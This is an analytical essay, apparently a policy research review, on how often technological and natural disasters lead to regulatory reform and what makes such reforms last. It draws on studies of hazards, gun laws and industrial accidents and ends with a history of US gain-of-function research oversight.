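Suppose that 100 serious disasters happen and 10 lead to reform. Historians prefer to write about disasters that had consequences, so the 12 they cover include 9 of those 10. Someone who read only their accounts might conclude that 75% of serious disasters lead to reform, when the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how large the error can be.

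| Invented example | Led to reform | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters that historians studied | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Disasters that historians ignored | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| All disasters | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose that 10 of 100 disasters lead to reform, and that historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 90. Someone who read only the histories would conclude that 75 percent of disasters lead to reform, when the real rate is 10 percent. Every history could be accurate, and reading them more carefully would not correct the error, because they leave out 87 disasters that led to no reform.

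It is hard to tell from the research on technological disasters how often reform follows them. *Policy Shock* (2017) contains case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that their main question was "not whether, but rather how" regulation changes after a crisis, so they studied cases in which some change typically followed. That is a sensible way to learn how reform works, but it can't tell us how often reform happens. They also quote two scholars who complained in 2007 that hardly anyone had tested the common belief that crises lead to regulation.

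Even a complete list of disasters would not show whether they cause policy change, because policy also changes without them. Balleisen and colleagues give the example of the US acid rain program, which Congress created in 1990 with no crisis beforehand. If 10 percent of comparable problems led to reform without a disaster, the disasters in the invented example would have made no difference.

The rate also depends on what counts as reform. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that Hurricane Katrina may have produced no significant regulatory change. But Congress reorganized the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 2006 because of its failures during Katrina, and a researcher with a broader definition of reform would count that.

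### Earthquakes, hurricanes and relief money

Disasters change what people discuss more easily than they change the law. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. The size of the change varies with the type of disaster and with how well the people who work on the problem have organized.

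Birkland (2005) linked far more policy change to earthquakes than to hurricanes. In his lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, he listed 16 laws, programs and studies from 1933 to 1994 and matched each to one or more earthquakes. Five of them went back to the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, including Californian laws on mapping active faults and on hospital safety. He traced two Californian laws passed in 1986 to an earthquake in Mexico City. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much.

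Birkland thinks one reason is that a large community of earthquake engineers and scientists pressed for a national program, which Congress created in 1977. Congress did not create a similar program for windstorms until 2004. Earthquakes also keep hitting the same state, and they strike without warning, whereas people can evacuate before a hurricane. Engineers can reduce earthquake damage by strengthening buildings, while reducing hurricane damage often means telling people not to build near the sea.

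This supports Kingdon's followers, who expect reform where experts have already prepared it. It also suggests that no single rate applies to all disasters. But Birkland's list starts with laws and traces them back to earthquakes, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to no law. It can show that earthquakes have led to more reform than hurricanes, but not what share of earthquakes or hurricanes led to reform.

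Birkland also examined what witnesses told Congress. Witnesses at earthquake hearings talked most about disaster relief when they discussed a particular earthquake, and most about the national program for reducing earthquake damage when they didn't. At hurricane hearings, relief was the leading subject in either case. An actual disaster seems to draw Congress toward helping the victims, which does little to reduce the harm from the next disaster.

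Congress has shown the same preference. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists 15 important federal laws on natural hazards from 1950 to 2004. The first eight all dealt with relief or flood insurance, although the insurance program required towns to adopt building standards. One of the eight, a 1956 flood insurance law, never took effect because the House refused to fund it. Congress later put more emphasis on prevention, but from 1988 to mid-1996 spending on the main federal grant program for prevention was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. A researcher who counted every law passed after a disaster would find many, but most of the money would be for repairs.

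### Natural hazards in 85 countries

Nohrstedt and colleagues' study of natural hazards largely avoids the selection problem, because it includes countries regardless of what they did after a disaster. In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-backed plan to reduce the damage from natural hazards. Countries then scored their own progress from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on 22 activities in areas such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers measured policy change as the change in a country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015.

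The study used an international database of disasters, with 10,976 natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011. Most of these events served only to establish each country's long-term average. The study then tested whether a country had more disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses in 2007–2011 than its own average.

Countries that had an unusually bad few years improved slightly less than others, when they should have improved the most if disasters drive reform. The relation was very weak. Averaged over all the statistical tests, a country whose disasters were twice as bad as usual reported roughly 0.08 points less progress on the five-point scale than a country with a normal period. Only six of the tests gave a statistically significant result.

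Still, 63 of the 85 countries raised their scores. Swaziland reported the largest increase, although disasters there had affected fewer people than usual. All these governments had recently promised the UN that they would improve, which probably explains the increases better than disasters do. A historian who looked at only one of the 63 could write a convincing account of how a bad flood led to reform there, but comparison with other countries makes such an account doubtful.

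Similar disasters also had very different results. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their normal level. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase of any country, while Japan's did not change.

Japan's score of zero also shows that the measure can miss large changes. Its disasters included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident, after which Japan shut down its reactors and set up a new nuclear regulator. But the 22 activities concerned natural hazards in general, and Japan may have thought it was already doing well on them.

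Self-reported scores are also unreliable because officials in different countries may have understood the scale differently. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to exaggerate, because no money depended on the scores. But they checked the scores against published research for only two countries, Swaziland and Chile.

A more serious limitation is that most of the disasters were not focusing events in Birkland's sense. A flood qualified for the database if it killed ten people or affected a hundred, and many countries have such floods every year. The study is good evidence against the broad claim that more disasters, or worse ones, generally lead to more reform, but much weaker evidence about a single extraordinary event such as Chernobyl, because an average over 85 countries could easily hide its effect.

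### Which disasters cities respond to

Studies of national governments could also miss reform by cities, which do much of the work of preparing for floods and heat waves. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. The number and severity of recent disasters had only a limited effect on how many measures a city took.

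The number of deaths generally made no difference to how many measures cities took. Cities did take more measures after disasters with larger economic losses, mainly in countries with stable politics and civil services that reward merit. The researchers suggest that an expensive disaster may mobilize powerful economic interests, while victims' groups have less influence. They also note that wealth could explain the pattern, because rich countries have more valuable property to lose and more capable governments.

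Cities were more likely to act if their last disaster was recent, as Downs would expect. Those that suffered more disasters also took fewer measures against hazards they had not recently experienced. This may be partly a result of the definitions, because once a city has had a flood, a storm and a heat wave, few of its measures can still count as preparation for a new kind of hazard. These cities may also be making the common mistake of preparing only for the last disaster.

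These results come from cities that chose to report what they were doing, and almost nine in ten were in high-income or upper-middle-income countries. The data also do not show when a city first adopted a measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters thought to have prompted them.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

A mass shooting fits Birkland's definition better than an ordinary flood does. It also allows a better test, because American states write most gun laws and researchers can compare a state that has had a shooting with states that have not.

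*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15 percent more firearm bills than they otherwise would have, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Shootings with more deaths had larger effects. Mass shootings drew a lot of legislative attention relative to their share of American gun deaths, which was about 0.13 percent.

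However, only about one in six of the firearm bills became law. If the extra bills passed at the same rate, they would add roughly one law for every three mass shootings.

Shootings put guns on the agenda, but the party in power decided what to do about them, and the laws that passed often differed from what people demanding reform wanted. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions, or on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed. Someone who believes that armed citizens can stop a shooter would see a looser law as a sensible response.

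The result on tightening is less certain than the result on bills. Pairs of readers classified each law from a summary, and they agreed only 52 percent of the time. Luca and colleagues could therefore use just 37 percent of the laws when they examined whether laws tightened or loosened policy, so they could have missed a modest increase in tightening.

Their method also cannot detect a national response. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, Connecticut, New York and Maryland all tightened their gun laws. New York and Maryland would mostly serve as comparison states in this study, which makes the effect in Connecticut look smaller. Luca and colleagues checked for effects on neighboring states and found nothing significant on average, but a famous shooting can influence states much farther away.

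### Whether legislators change their votes

A shooting might lead to new laws by changing legislators' minds or by forcing a vote on a measure that a majority already supported. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, examined whether legislators changed their minds. They used votes on firearm bills from 2011 to 2022 to give each state legislator a yearly score from −1 (least supportive of gun control) to 1 (most supportive). They then compared legislators whose districts had a mass shooting with colleagues in the same state whose districts never had one.

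In California, the shootings changed affected legislators' scores by an average of −0.023, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a shift of about 0.15 away from gun control or 0.11 toward it. The average Democrat and the average Republican were 0.7 apart, so the study can rule out a large average shift but not a small one. When the researchers added five more states, for a total of 28 shootings and 1,864 legislators, they again found no change on average. Georgia was an exception, but the sample included only one shooting there.

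Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five current and former California legislators whose districts had experienced a shooting. Most thought they had responded strongly, for example by introducing bills or voting for measures they would otherwise have opposed. Their voting records showed little sign of this, so researchers should be careful about accepting a politician's word that a disaster changed policy.

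When the researchers looked at shootings one at a time, they found significant shifts toward gun control after eight and away from it after nine, so real changes in opposite directions may be canceling out. But each of these estimates is based on the votes of only one or two affected legislators, who could have changed their votes for many other reasons.

Comparing legislators within a state also misses the effect of any event that changes votes across the whole legislature. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. About three weeks later, the state's Republican government raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21. Legislators from all over Florida voted for the law, so comparing those near Parkland with the rest would miss much of the change.

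Guns are also an unusually partisan issue. A Democrat who already votes for every gun control bill cannot become more supportive, and one Republican told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders threatened to withdraw support from anyone who spoke up. In 1989, few politicians had such fixed positions on double-hulled tankers. Disasters may influence policy more on technical subjects where the parties have not yet taken sides.

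### Industrial and technological disasters

The closest thing to a statistical study of technological disasters covers only five. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined how members of the US House of Representatives voted after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. His data included 380 votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important. Fifteen were on measures connected to one of the five disasters.

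Attention rose and fell much as Downs described. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979–80, but only three times in 1987–88.

Surprisingly, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster-related measures than on other environmental votes in the same year. They were also somewhat more likely to miss those votes, perhaps because they did not want to oppose a popular cause in public.

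Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists ask for more after a disaster. Sponsors of disaster-related measures took the environmental side in 73 percent of their votes, compared with 57 percent for other sponsors, and they probably proposed stricter rules than Congress usually considers. When Kahn accounted for sponsors' voting records, the difference in how members voted on disaster-related and other measures almost disappeared. Members apparently treated disaster-related measures much like any others from an equally committed environmentalist, so the disasters do not seem to have changed many members' views.

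The effect varied widely around this average from one disaster to another. Members were 15 percentage points more likely to take the environmental side on votes related to Love Canal, but 27 points less likely on those related to Chernobyl. Kahn also compared a 1975 vote and a 1987 vote on raising the limit on what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Of the 129 members who voted both times, only five switched to supporting a higher limit, while 25 switched to opposing one, even though Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had happened in between.

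Yet in 1988 Congress did raise the limit, to about $7 billion. Individual votes can be a poor guide to what becomes law. Kahn's data also probably omit the best evidence that the Exxon Valdez changed Congress, the House's nearly unanimous vote for its oil spill bill in 1989, because the League generally leaves out votes on which almost everyone agreed. The House held eight votes on oil spills that day, and the close ones on amendments were more likely to enter the data.

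The reforms that followed also differed greatly in cost. By 2000 the government had spent about $30 billion on Superfund, which followed Love Canal. The law that followed Bhopal created a public inventory of toxic emissions, which in 2004 received $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.4 billion budget. Counting each as one reform would hide this difference, although a cheap disclosure rule can change how companies behave.

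All five of Kahn's disasters received heavy news coverage and led to votes in Congress, so they cannot show how often industrial accidents have those effects. He mentions a 1986 chemical spill in Basel, Switzerland, that killed fish along the Rhine but received relatively little coverage. That spill still prompted European governments to agree on a cleanup program for the river, a response that a study of Congress would not cover.

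Transport has better records of what happens after ordinary accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board tracks its safety recommendations and reports that agencies and companies eventually act on most of them. That is a far higher rate of change than the studies of natural hazards suggest. But many of the recommendations are for small changes, such as a revised inspection procedure, and the board has an incentive to recommend what people will accept. It also cannot make Congress pass a law such as the Railway Safety Act.

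There seems to be no comparable record that tracks every serious accident or failure at chemical plants, nuclear reactors or banks, including those that led to no reform. *Policy Shock* covers these fields in depth, but its contributors chose their cases for a different purpose.

### What "reliably" would require

Disasters reliably bring reform if most serious disasters lead to reform and reform is much more likely after a disaster than without one. Mass shootings meet a version of this standard for bills, since legislators introduce more of them than they otherwise would, but not for laws that restrict guns.

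To test the claim for technological disasters, researchers would need a list of accidents chosen by deaths, damage or another measure that does not depend on how governments responded. They would have to define reform beforehand, for example as a binding rule that addresses the risk and takes effect within ten years. A much shorter limit would miss slow reforms like the first Seveso directive. Researchers would also need comparable industries or countries that had no accident.

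The list could be fairly short. If 6 of 30 accidents led to reform, to use invented numbers again, the estimated rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 39 percent. We could then reject the claim that most accidents lead to reform, but the interval would be too wide to tell whether reform follows one accident in ten or one in three.

Nobody appears to have done this, so the claim that technological disasters reliably bring reform is unproven. The evidence on natural hazards counts against it only indirectly. Kahn points out that people often blame an industrial accident on a greedy company, which a government can regulate, whereas a flood usually has no such obvious culprit. Technological disasters may therefore lead to reform more often than floods do. But a company can also hire lobbyists, and in the disaster-related votes Kahn studied, members of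 Congress who received more of their campaign money from corporations were less likely to support the environmental side.

Until someone compiles a proper list of cases, it is safest to assume that a serious accident will lead to hearings and bills, but probably not to a binding new law. Such a law is probably more likely where engineers already agree on a remedy and the political parties have not taken sides, as with earthquakes in California.

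## What makes a reform survive after attention has gone

Even when an accident leads to a binding rule, the companies that opposed it still have their lobbyists and can try again under a friendlier government. They can weaken the rule without repealing it if a regulator misses deadlines or grants exemptions, or if Congress passes a later law that works against it. The political scientist Eric Patashnik calls this last method "smothering," because the reform stays on the books while newer policies defeat its purpose. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that most of the reforms Patashnik followed after their adoption in *Reforms at Risk* ended up weakened or almost gone.

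### How a reform creates its own defenders

Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes who has something to lose. Once people receive benefits, companies buy equipment, and agencies hire staff, they all have a reason to oppose repeal. Political scientists call this process policy feedback. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer contrast Medicare, which was running within a year of its passage in 1965, with the original Social Security program, which began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Social Security was losing popularity to a rival program that paid immediately, so Congress moved the first payments up to 1940.

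A law can also last because it removes the institutions its opponents relied on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the procedure for writing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists used it to win new loopholes.

Safety rules are a hard case for this theory, because the people they help rarely know it. Nobody can identify the residents who would have died in an explosion that didn't happen. Safety rules therefore depend mostly on investments and institutions to defend them. Patashnik and Zelizer add that a reform that began in a crisis has a further weakness, since opponents can say the crisis is over.

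Having beneficiaries does not always protect a reform, either. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* predicted that the clean energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, partly because many Republican districts benefited from them. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the tax credits prematurely. But in July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, although it did not repeal the whole act.

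### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, is more pessimistic. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in financial reform. A crash makes the public angry enough to overpower the banks, and Congress passes strict rules. As the anger fades, regulators hesitate to put the rules into effect, enforcement weakens, and eventually Congress loosens the law. This is Olson's argument about small, well-organized groups, applied to the years after a law passes.

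Parts of the Dodd-Frank Act were soon weakened or never carried out. The act called for limits on bankers' incentive pay, but *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) found that regulators had drafted such rules and adopted none. Congress also raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the closest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thinks $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high, which would make part of the increase a sensible correction.

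By contrast, the main financial laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century before serious loosening began. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 produced memorable wrongdoers whose misconduct the new rules addressed. After 2008, few voters understood what makes a banking system fragile, and almost everyone likes easy credit. If this is right, rules made after an oil spill should last longer than rules made after a banking crisis, because voters can understand a burning drilling rig much more easily than a bank's balance sheet.

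Romano holds nearly the opposite view. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that each crisis adds costly rules that Congress finds hard to remove. Both views can be partly right, because a statute may stay in force for decades while regulators loosen the rules they wrote under it.

Coffee's curve is also difficult to test because it gives little indication of when to expect the retreat. It began within about two years of Dodd-Frank, but Parliament's ban on private companies after the South Sea Bubble of 1720 lasted about a century. The curve may not apply outside the United States. Coffee found no similar retreat in Europe, where no single election can change control of the European Union. The Seveso directives on chemical accidents have had the same protection.

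### How often Congress changes its own laws

In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012, because no government publication lists them. They then used survival analysis to estimate how long laws last. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority.

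These two conditions strengthen each other. According to the model, an increase of one standard deviation in Republican unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal when the party took over Congress in 1995, after decades mostly out of power. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years.

Repeal is difficult. Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Most successful repeals come within ten years of a law's passage. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so working well may not protect a safety law from repeal.

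Amendments are more common than repeals. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress is more likely to amend a law if it passed over more opposition, or if a diverse coalition made it rather than a strong, united one. Disaster laws tend to face little opposition, which protects them, but they also tend to come from diverse coalitions. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, passed without a single opposing vote, but a Democratic Congress had to agree on it with a Republican president. An amendment can strengthen a law, so a high rate of amendment doesn't prove that reforms decay.

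All of these studies cover statutes. But many of the reforms that follow a disaster are agency rules or executive orders, which a new administration can undo without Congress.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that a reform has the same chance *h* of being reversed in every year. The chance that it is still in force after *t* years is then

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

Even a small yearly risk of reversal adds up. A reform with a 5 percent chance of being reversed each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

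| Yearly chance of reversal | In force after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The top row is realistic for some policies. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that found a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. Safety rules are probably more likely to end, because they impose costs on companies and seldom have beneficiaries who will lobby for them.

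The formula also shows how losses accumulate across stages. If 20 percent of serious accidents led to a binding reform and 60 percent of those reforms lasted ten years, only 12 percent of serious accidents would lead to a reform that lasted ten years.

In reality the risk is not constant. A reform might be safe while its supporters govern and in danger only when its opponents take office. If opponents took office twice in ten years, with a 23 percent chance of ending the reform each time, its chance of surviving would again be about 60 percent. The number of hostile governments a reform has outlasted would then matter most, and its age would be a rough proxy for that number.

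The risk also seems to fall with time, but this can happen even if no reform becomes safer as it ages, because fragile reforms tend to go first. If half of all reforms are fragile, with a 10 percent yearly risk, and half are sturdy, with a 1 percent risk, the average risk begins at 5.5 percent. After ten years most of the fragile reforms have gone, and the average risk among those that remain is 3.5 percent. To show that reforms become safer with age, researchers need to find the people or investments that protect them.

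### Lac-Mégantic: the brakes and the tank cars

On July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. American railroads were carrying large amounts of similar oil, and several of their trains also derailed and burned. In May 2015 the US Department of Transportation issued a rule whose main requirements were that owners replace or rebuild weak tank cars and that long trains of flammable liquids have electronically controlled brakes. These brakes act on every car at once, while ordinary air brakes act on one car after another as the signal moves along the train.

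Railroads said the brakes were expensive and unreliable. In December 2015 Congress told the department to study them again and drop the requirement if the costs exceeded the benefits. The department found that they did, partly because it now expected railroads to carry less oil, and it repealed the requirement in September 2018. Reporters later discovered that the department had left out more than $100 million in damage that the brakes might prevent. The department corrected the figures but said the result was the same.

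Romano could fairly cite the brake rule as a poorly matched remedy. The rule called for brakes that stop a moving train faster, but the Lac-Mégantic train ran away because its air brakes leaked while it was parked and its engineer had set too few handbrakes.

The tank car requirement survived. The law that put the brake requirement in doubt also extended the replacement of old cars to those carrying any flammable liquid, with the last deadline in 2029. Railroads had themselves asked for stronger cars. They would have to deal with any derailment, but shippers and leasing companies own most of the cars and would pay for the new ones.

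### West, Texas: a rule that changes with the president

On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new accident rules on January 13, 2017, one week before Obama left office. The rules would require some companies to consider safer technology, and companies that had an accident to look for the root cause and hire an outside auditor.

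The Trump administration tried to delay the rules, but a federal court stopped it in 2018. In December 2019 the EPA repealed most of the major provisions. The Biden administration restored and extended them in March 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on February 24, would cut them back again, including the provisions on safer technology. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year.

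The EPA estimates that the cuts would save companies about $240 million a year and argues that no specific data show that some of the current requirements prevent accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants to keep the 2024 rule, says in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* that the cuts closely match the industry's "wish list."

The link between the rules and the disaster was weak from the start, because the EPA's program does not cover ammonium nitrate. In 2016 federal investigators announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Others disputed this, but the EPA cited the finding when it reconsidered the rules. A dispute over the cause of a disaster can therefore weaken a reform years after it is adopted.

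The EPA's basic program for preventing chemical accidents has survived all of these reversals. Congress required it in a 1990 statute, so no president can abolish it alone. The presidents have fought over what the EPA added later.

### Deepwater Horizon: the regulator and the wells

When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, a single federal agency was responsible for leasing the seabed to oil companies, collecting the revenue and policing safety. The Interior Department split up these jobs to reduce the conflict of interest, and by October 2011 leasing and safety had separate bureaus and revenue had its own office.

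The Interior Department separated leasing, safety and revenue through orders signed by its secretary. The House passed a bill in 2010 to write a similar split into law, but the Senate did not pass it. On July 10, 2026, Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that put leasing and safety back in one bureau and left revenue separate. Burgum argued in the order that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and that the disaster came mainly from companies' operational failures. The presidential commission on the blowout had also blamed the companies, but it called for reform of government oversight as well.

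Democrats and environmental groups objected to the merger. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators of offshore regulation also warned about its effect on safety. Several Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditors to examine the merger, which came with a proposal to cut the bureaus' staff by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an April article on Representative Jared Huffman's website, reports that some members of Congress did not seem to know about the plan. The split had lasted almost fifteen years, long enough to pass a ten-year test of durability, before a single signature ended it.

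The technical rules have lasted better. In April 2016 the safety bureau issued a well control rule, with stricter standards for well design and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal a well in an emergency. The rule drew partly on standards the industry had written. The first Trump administration loosened roughly a fifth of its provisions in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. The 2026 order that merged the bureaus left the well control and blowout preventer standards in force.

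### Three Mile Island: rules and an industry inspector

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, notes that these changes improved safety but raised costs. The new rules stayed largely in place for more than four decades. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, so even these rules may change.

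The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, its inspection body, nine months after the accident, and the institute is still at work 47 years later. No law requires it to exist. It lasts because each company has a reason to worry about the others, since one company's meltdown could turn the public or Congress against every reactor in the country. A bad rating from the institute also costs a company money, because the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. However, the institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is as strict as it used to be.

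### Legal form, industry support or sunk investment

The table lists seven reforms that followed the four accidents.

| Event and reform | Legal form | Adopted | Weakened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic: electronic brakes | Agency rule | May 2015 | September 2018 | Repealed |
| Lac-Mégantic: stronger tank cars | Agency rule, then also statute | May 2015 | No | In force; last deadline in 2029 |
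| West: additions to chemical accident rules | Agency rule | January 2017 | December 2019 | Restored in 2024; new cuts proposed in February 2026 |
| Deepwater Horizon: separate leasing and safety bureaus | Secretary's orders | 2010–2011 | July 2026 | Reversed |
| Deepwater Horizon: well control rule | Agency rule | April 2016 | May 2019 | In force as of July, partly restored in 2023 |
| Three Mile Island: emergency planning rules | Agency rule | August 1980 | Not substantially before 2025 | Under review since the 2025 order |
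| Three Mile Island: industry inspection body | Voluntary | December 1979 | No | Operating |

Legal form is a poor guide to which of these reforms survived. The brake requirement was a formal agency rule and lasted three years, while the industry's inspection body has no legal force and has outlasted all the others. But legal form does affect how hard a reform is to undo. The Transportation Department had to finish a study before it repealed the brake requirement, and a court stopped the EPA's attempt at a quick delay, but Burgum only had to sign an order. A later president could withdraw the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research nearly as easily. None of the reforms in the table began as a statute, so it can't show how much a statute helps, but the Oil Pollution Act and the EPA's basic chemical program suggest that it helps a lot.

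Industry support better explains which reforms survive. The clearest comparison in the table is between two requirements that came from the same disaster and appeared in the same rule. Railroads wanted stronger tank cars but fought the electronic brakes. Nuclear companies support their own inspection body, and chemical companies opposed the EPA's additions. But most of the well control rule survived even though oil companies objected to parts of it.

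Sunk investment is the explanation that best fits these cases. The government repealed the electronic brake requirement in 2018, three years before the first trains had to comply. Most of the important chemical provisions of 2017 were also due to take effect in 2021, and the EPA repealed them in 2019. Their replacements are due in May 2027, and the EPA may cut those too before companies have to comply. By contrast, most of the well control rule took effect in July 2016, six months before the change of administration, and companies could not recover what they had already spent on it. Tank car owners had also bought new cars and did not want to compete with cheaper old ones. The reversed split of the offshore regulator fits too, because the two bureaus already shared locations, as Interior's order notes, and there was little to undo.

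Sunk investment accounts for six of the seven outcomes if we count the nuclear emergency rules as survivors. The exception is the industry's inspection body, which depends on continuing support. An explanation with a 50 percent chance of being right in each case would get at least six of the seven right about 6 percent of the time. With three independent explanations of this kind, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 18 percent. These figures understate the risk of a spurious fit, because anyone who classifies the cases already knows how they ended.

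The cases are not independent, either. Nearly all the weakening happened under Donald Trump's two administrations, so the cases mostly show which reforms those administrations chose to attack. Investment and industry support are also hard to separate, because regulators tend to allow more time for expensive requirements, which companies fight hardest. The brake requirement might have failed even with an early deadline.

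A better test would compare many provisions that cost companies about the same but took effect at different times before a change of government. If investment protects a reform, those that took effect earlier should survive more often. If they do, reformers would have a good reason to set early deadlines, even though Romano blames haste for bad rules.

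## Gain-of-function oversight before COVID-19

Most US rules on gain-of-function research are conditions on federal funding, which an administration can adopt or drop without Congress. Between 2001 and 2019, new rules could be prompted by events well short of a catastrophe, such as two scientific papers in 2012 and a few laboratory accidents in 2014 in which nobody fell ill.

### Anthrax and mousepox

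In early 2001, two Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made mousepox more lethal. They had hoped to create a contraceptive to control pest mice, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. GAO cites later fears that terrorists could use similar techniques to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

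That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In June 2002, about nine months after the first letters, Congress passed a statute requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register and write security plans, and violators can be fined. The law is still in force and applies no matter who pays for the research. The Congressional Research Service reports that the program had 226 registered entities in 2023.

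The statute mainly controls who may hold a pathogen. The mousepox experiment had raised a separate problem, that well-meaning scientists might produce something dangerous or publish instructions for it. The National Research Council examined this problem in a 2004 report, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the Fink report described a "dual use dilemma," in which the same technology can serve medicine or bioterrorism. Also in 2004, HHS set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

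The board could only give advice. In 2007 it defined "dual-use research of concern" (roughly, research that others could directly misuse to cause harm) and recommended a process for reviewing it. The government adopted a review process in 2012, after a much more public controversy.

### The H5N1 experiments of 2011

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In late 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were about to publish papers on modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu might spread among humans. Critics feared that terrorists could copy the work or that a modified virus could escape.

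Federal officials asked NSABB for advice. The board first recommended removing some details from both papers, then reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised versions (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 of the researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on their own experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They defended the research as safe and important but acknowledged the public debate. They extended the moratorium several times and ended it after a year.

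The federal government issued its first policy on March 29, 2012. It covered federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins if the research could have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Agencies had to weigh the risks of such projects and could refuse to fund them. Epstein notes that the policy revived NSABB's 2007 recommendation and did not directly address the H5N1 dispute. Kingdon's followers would expect officials to reuse an old proposal in this way. The proposal was a poor fit for the dispute because it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much smaller risks.

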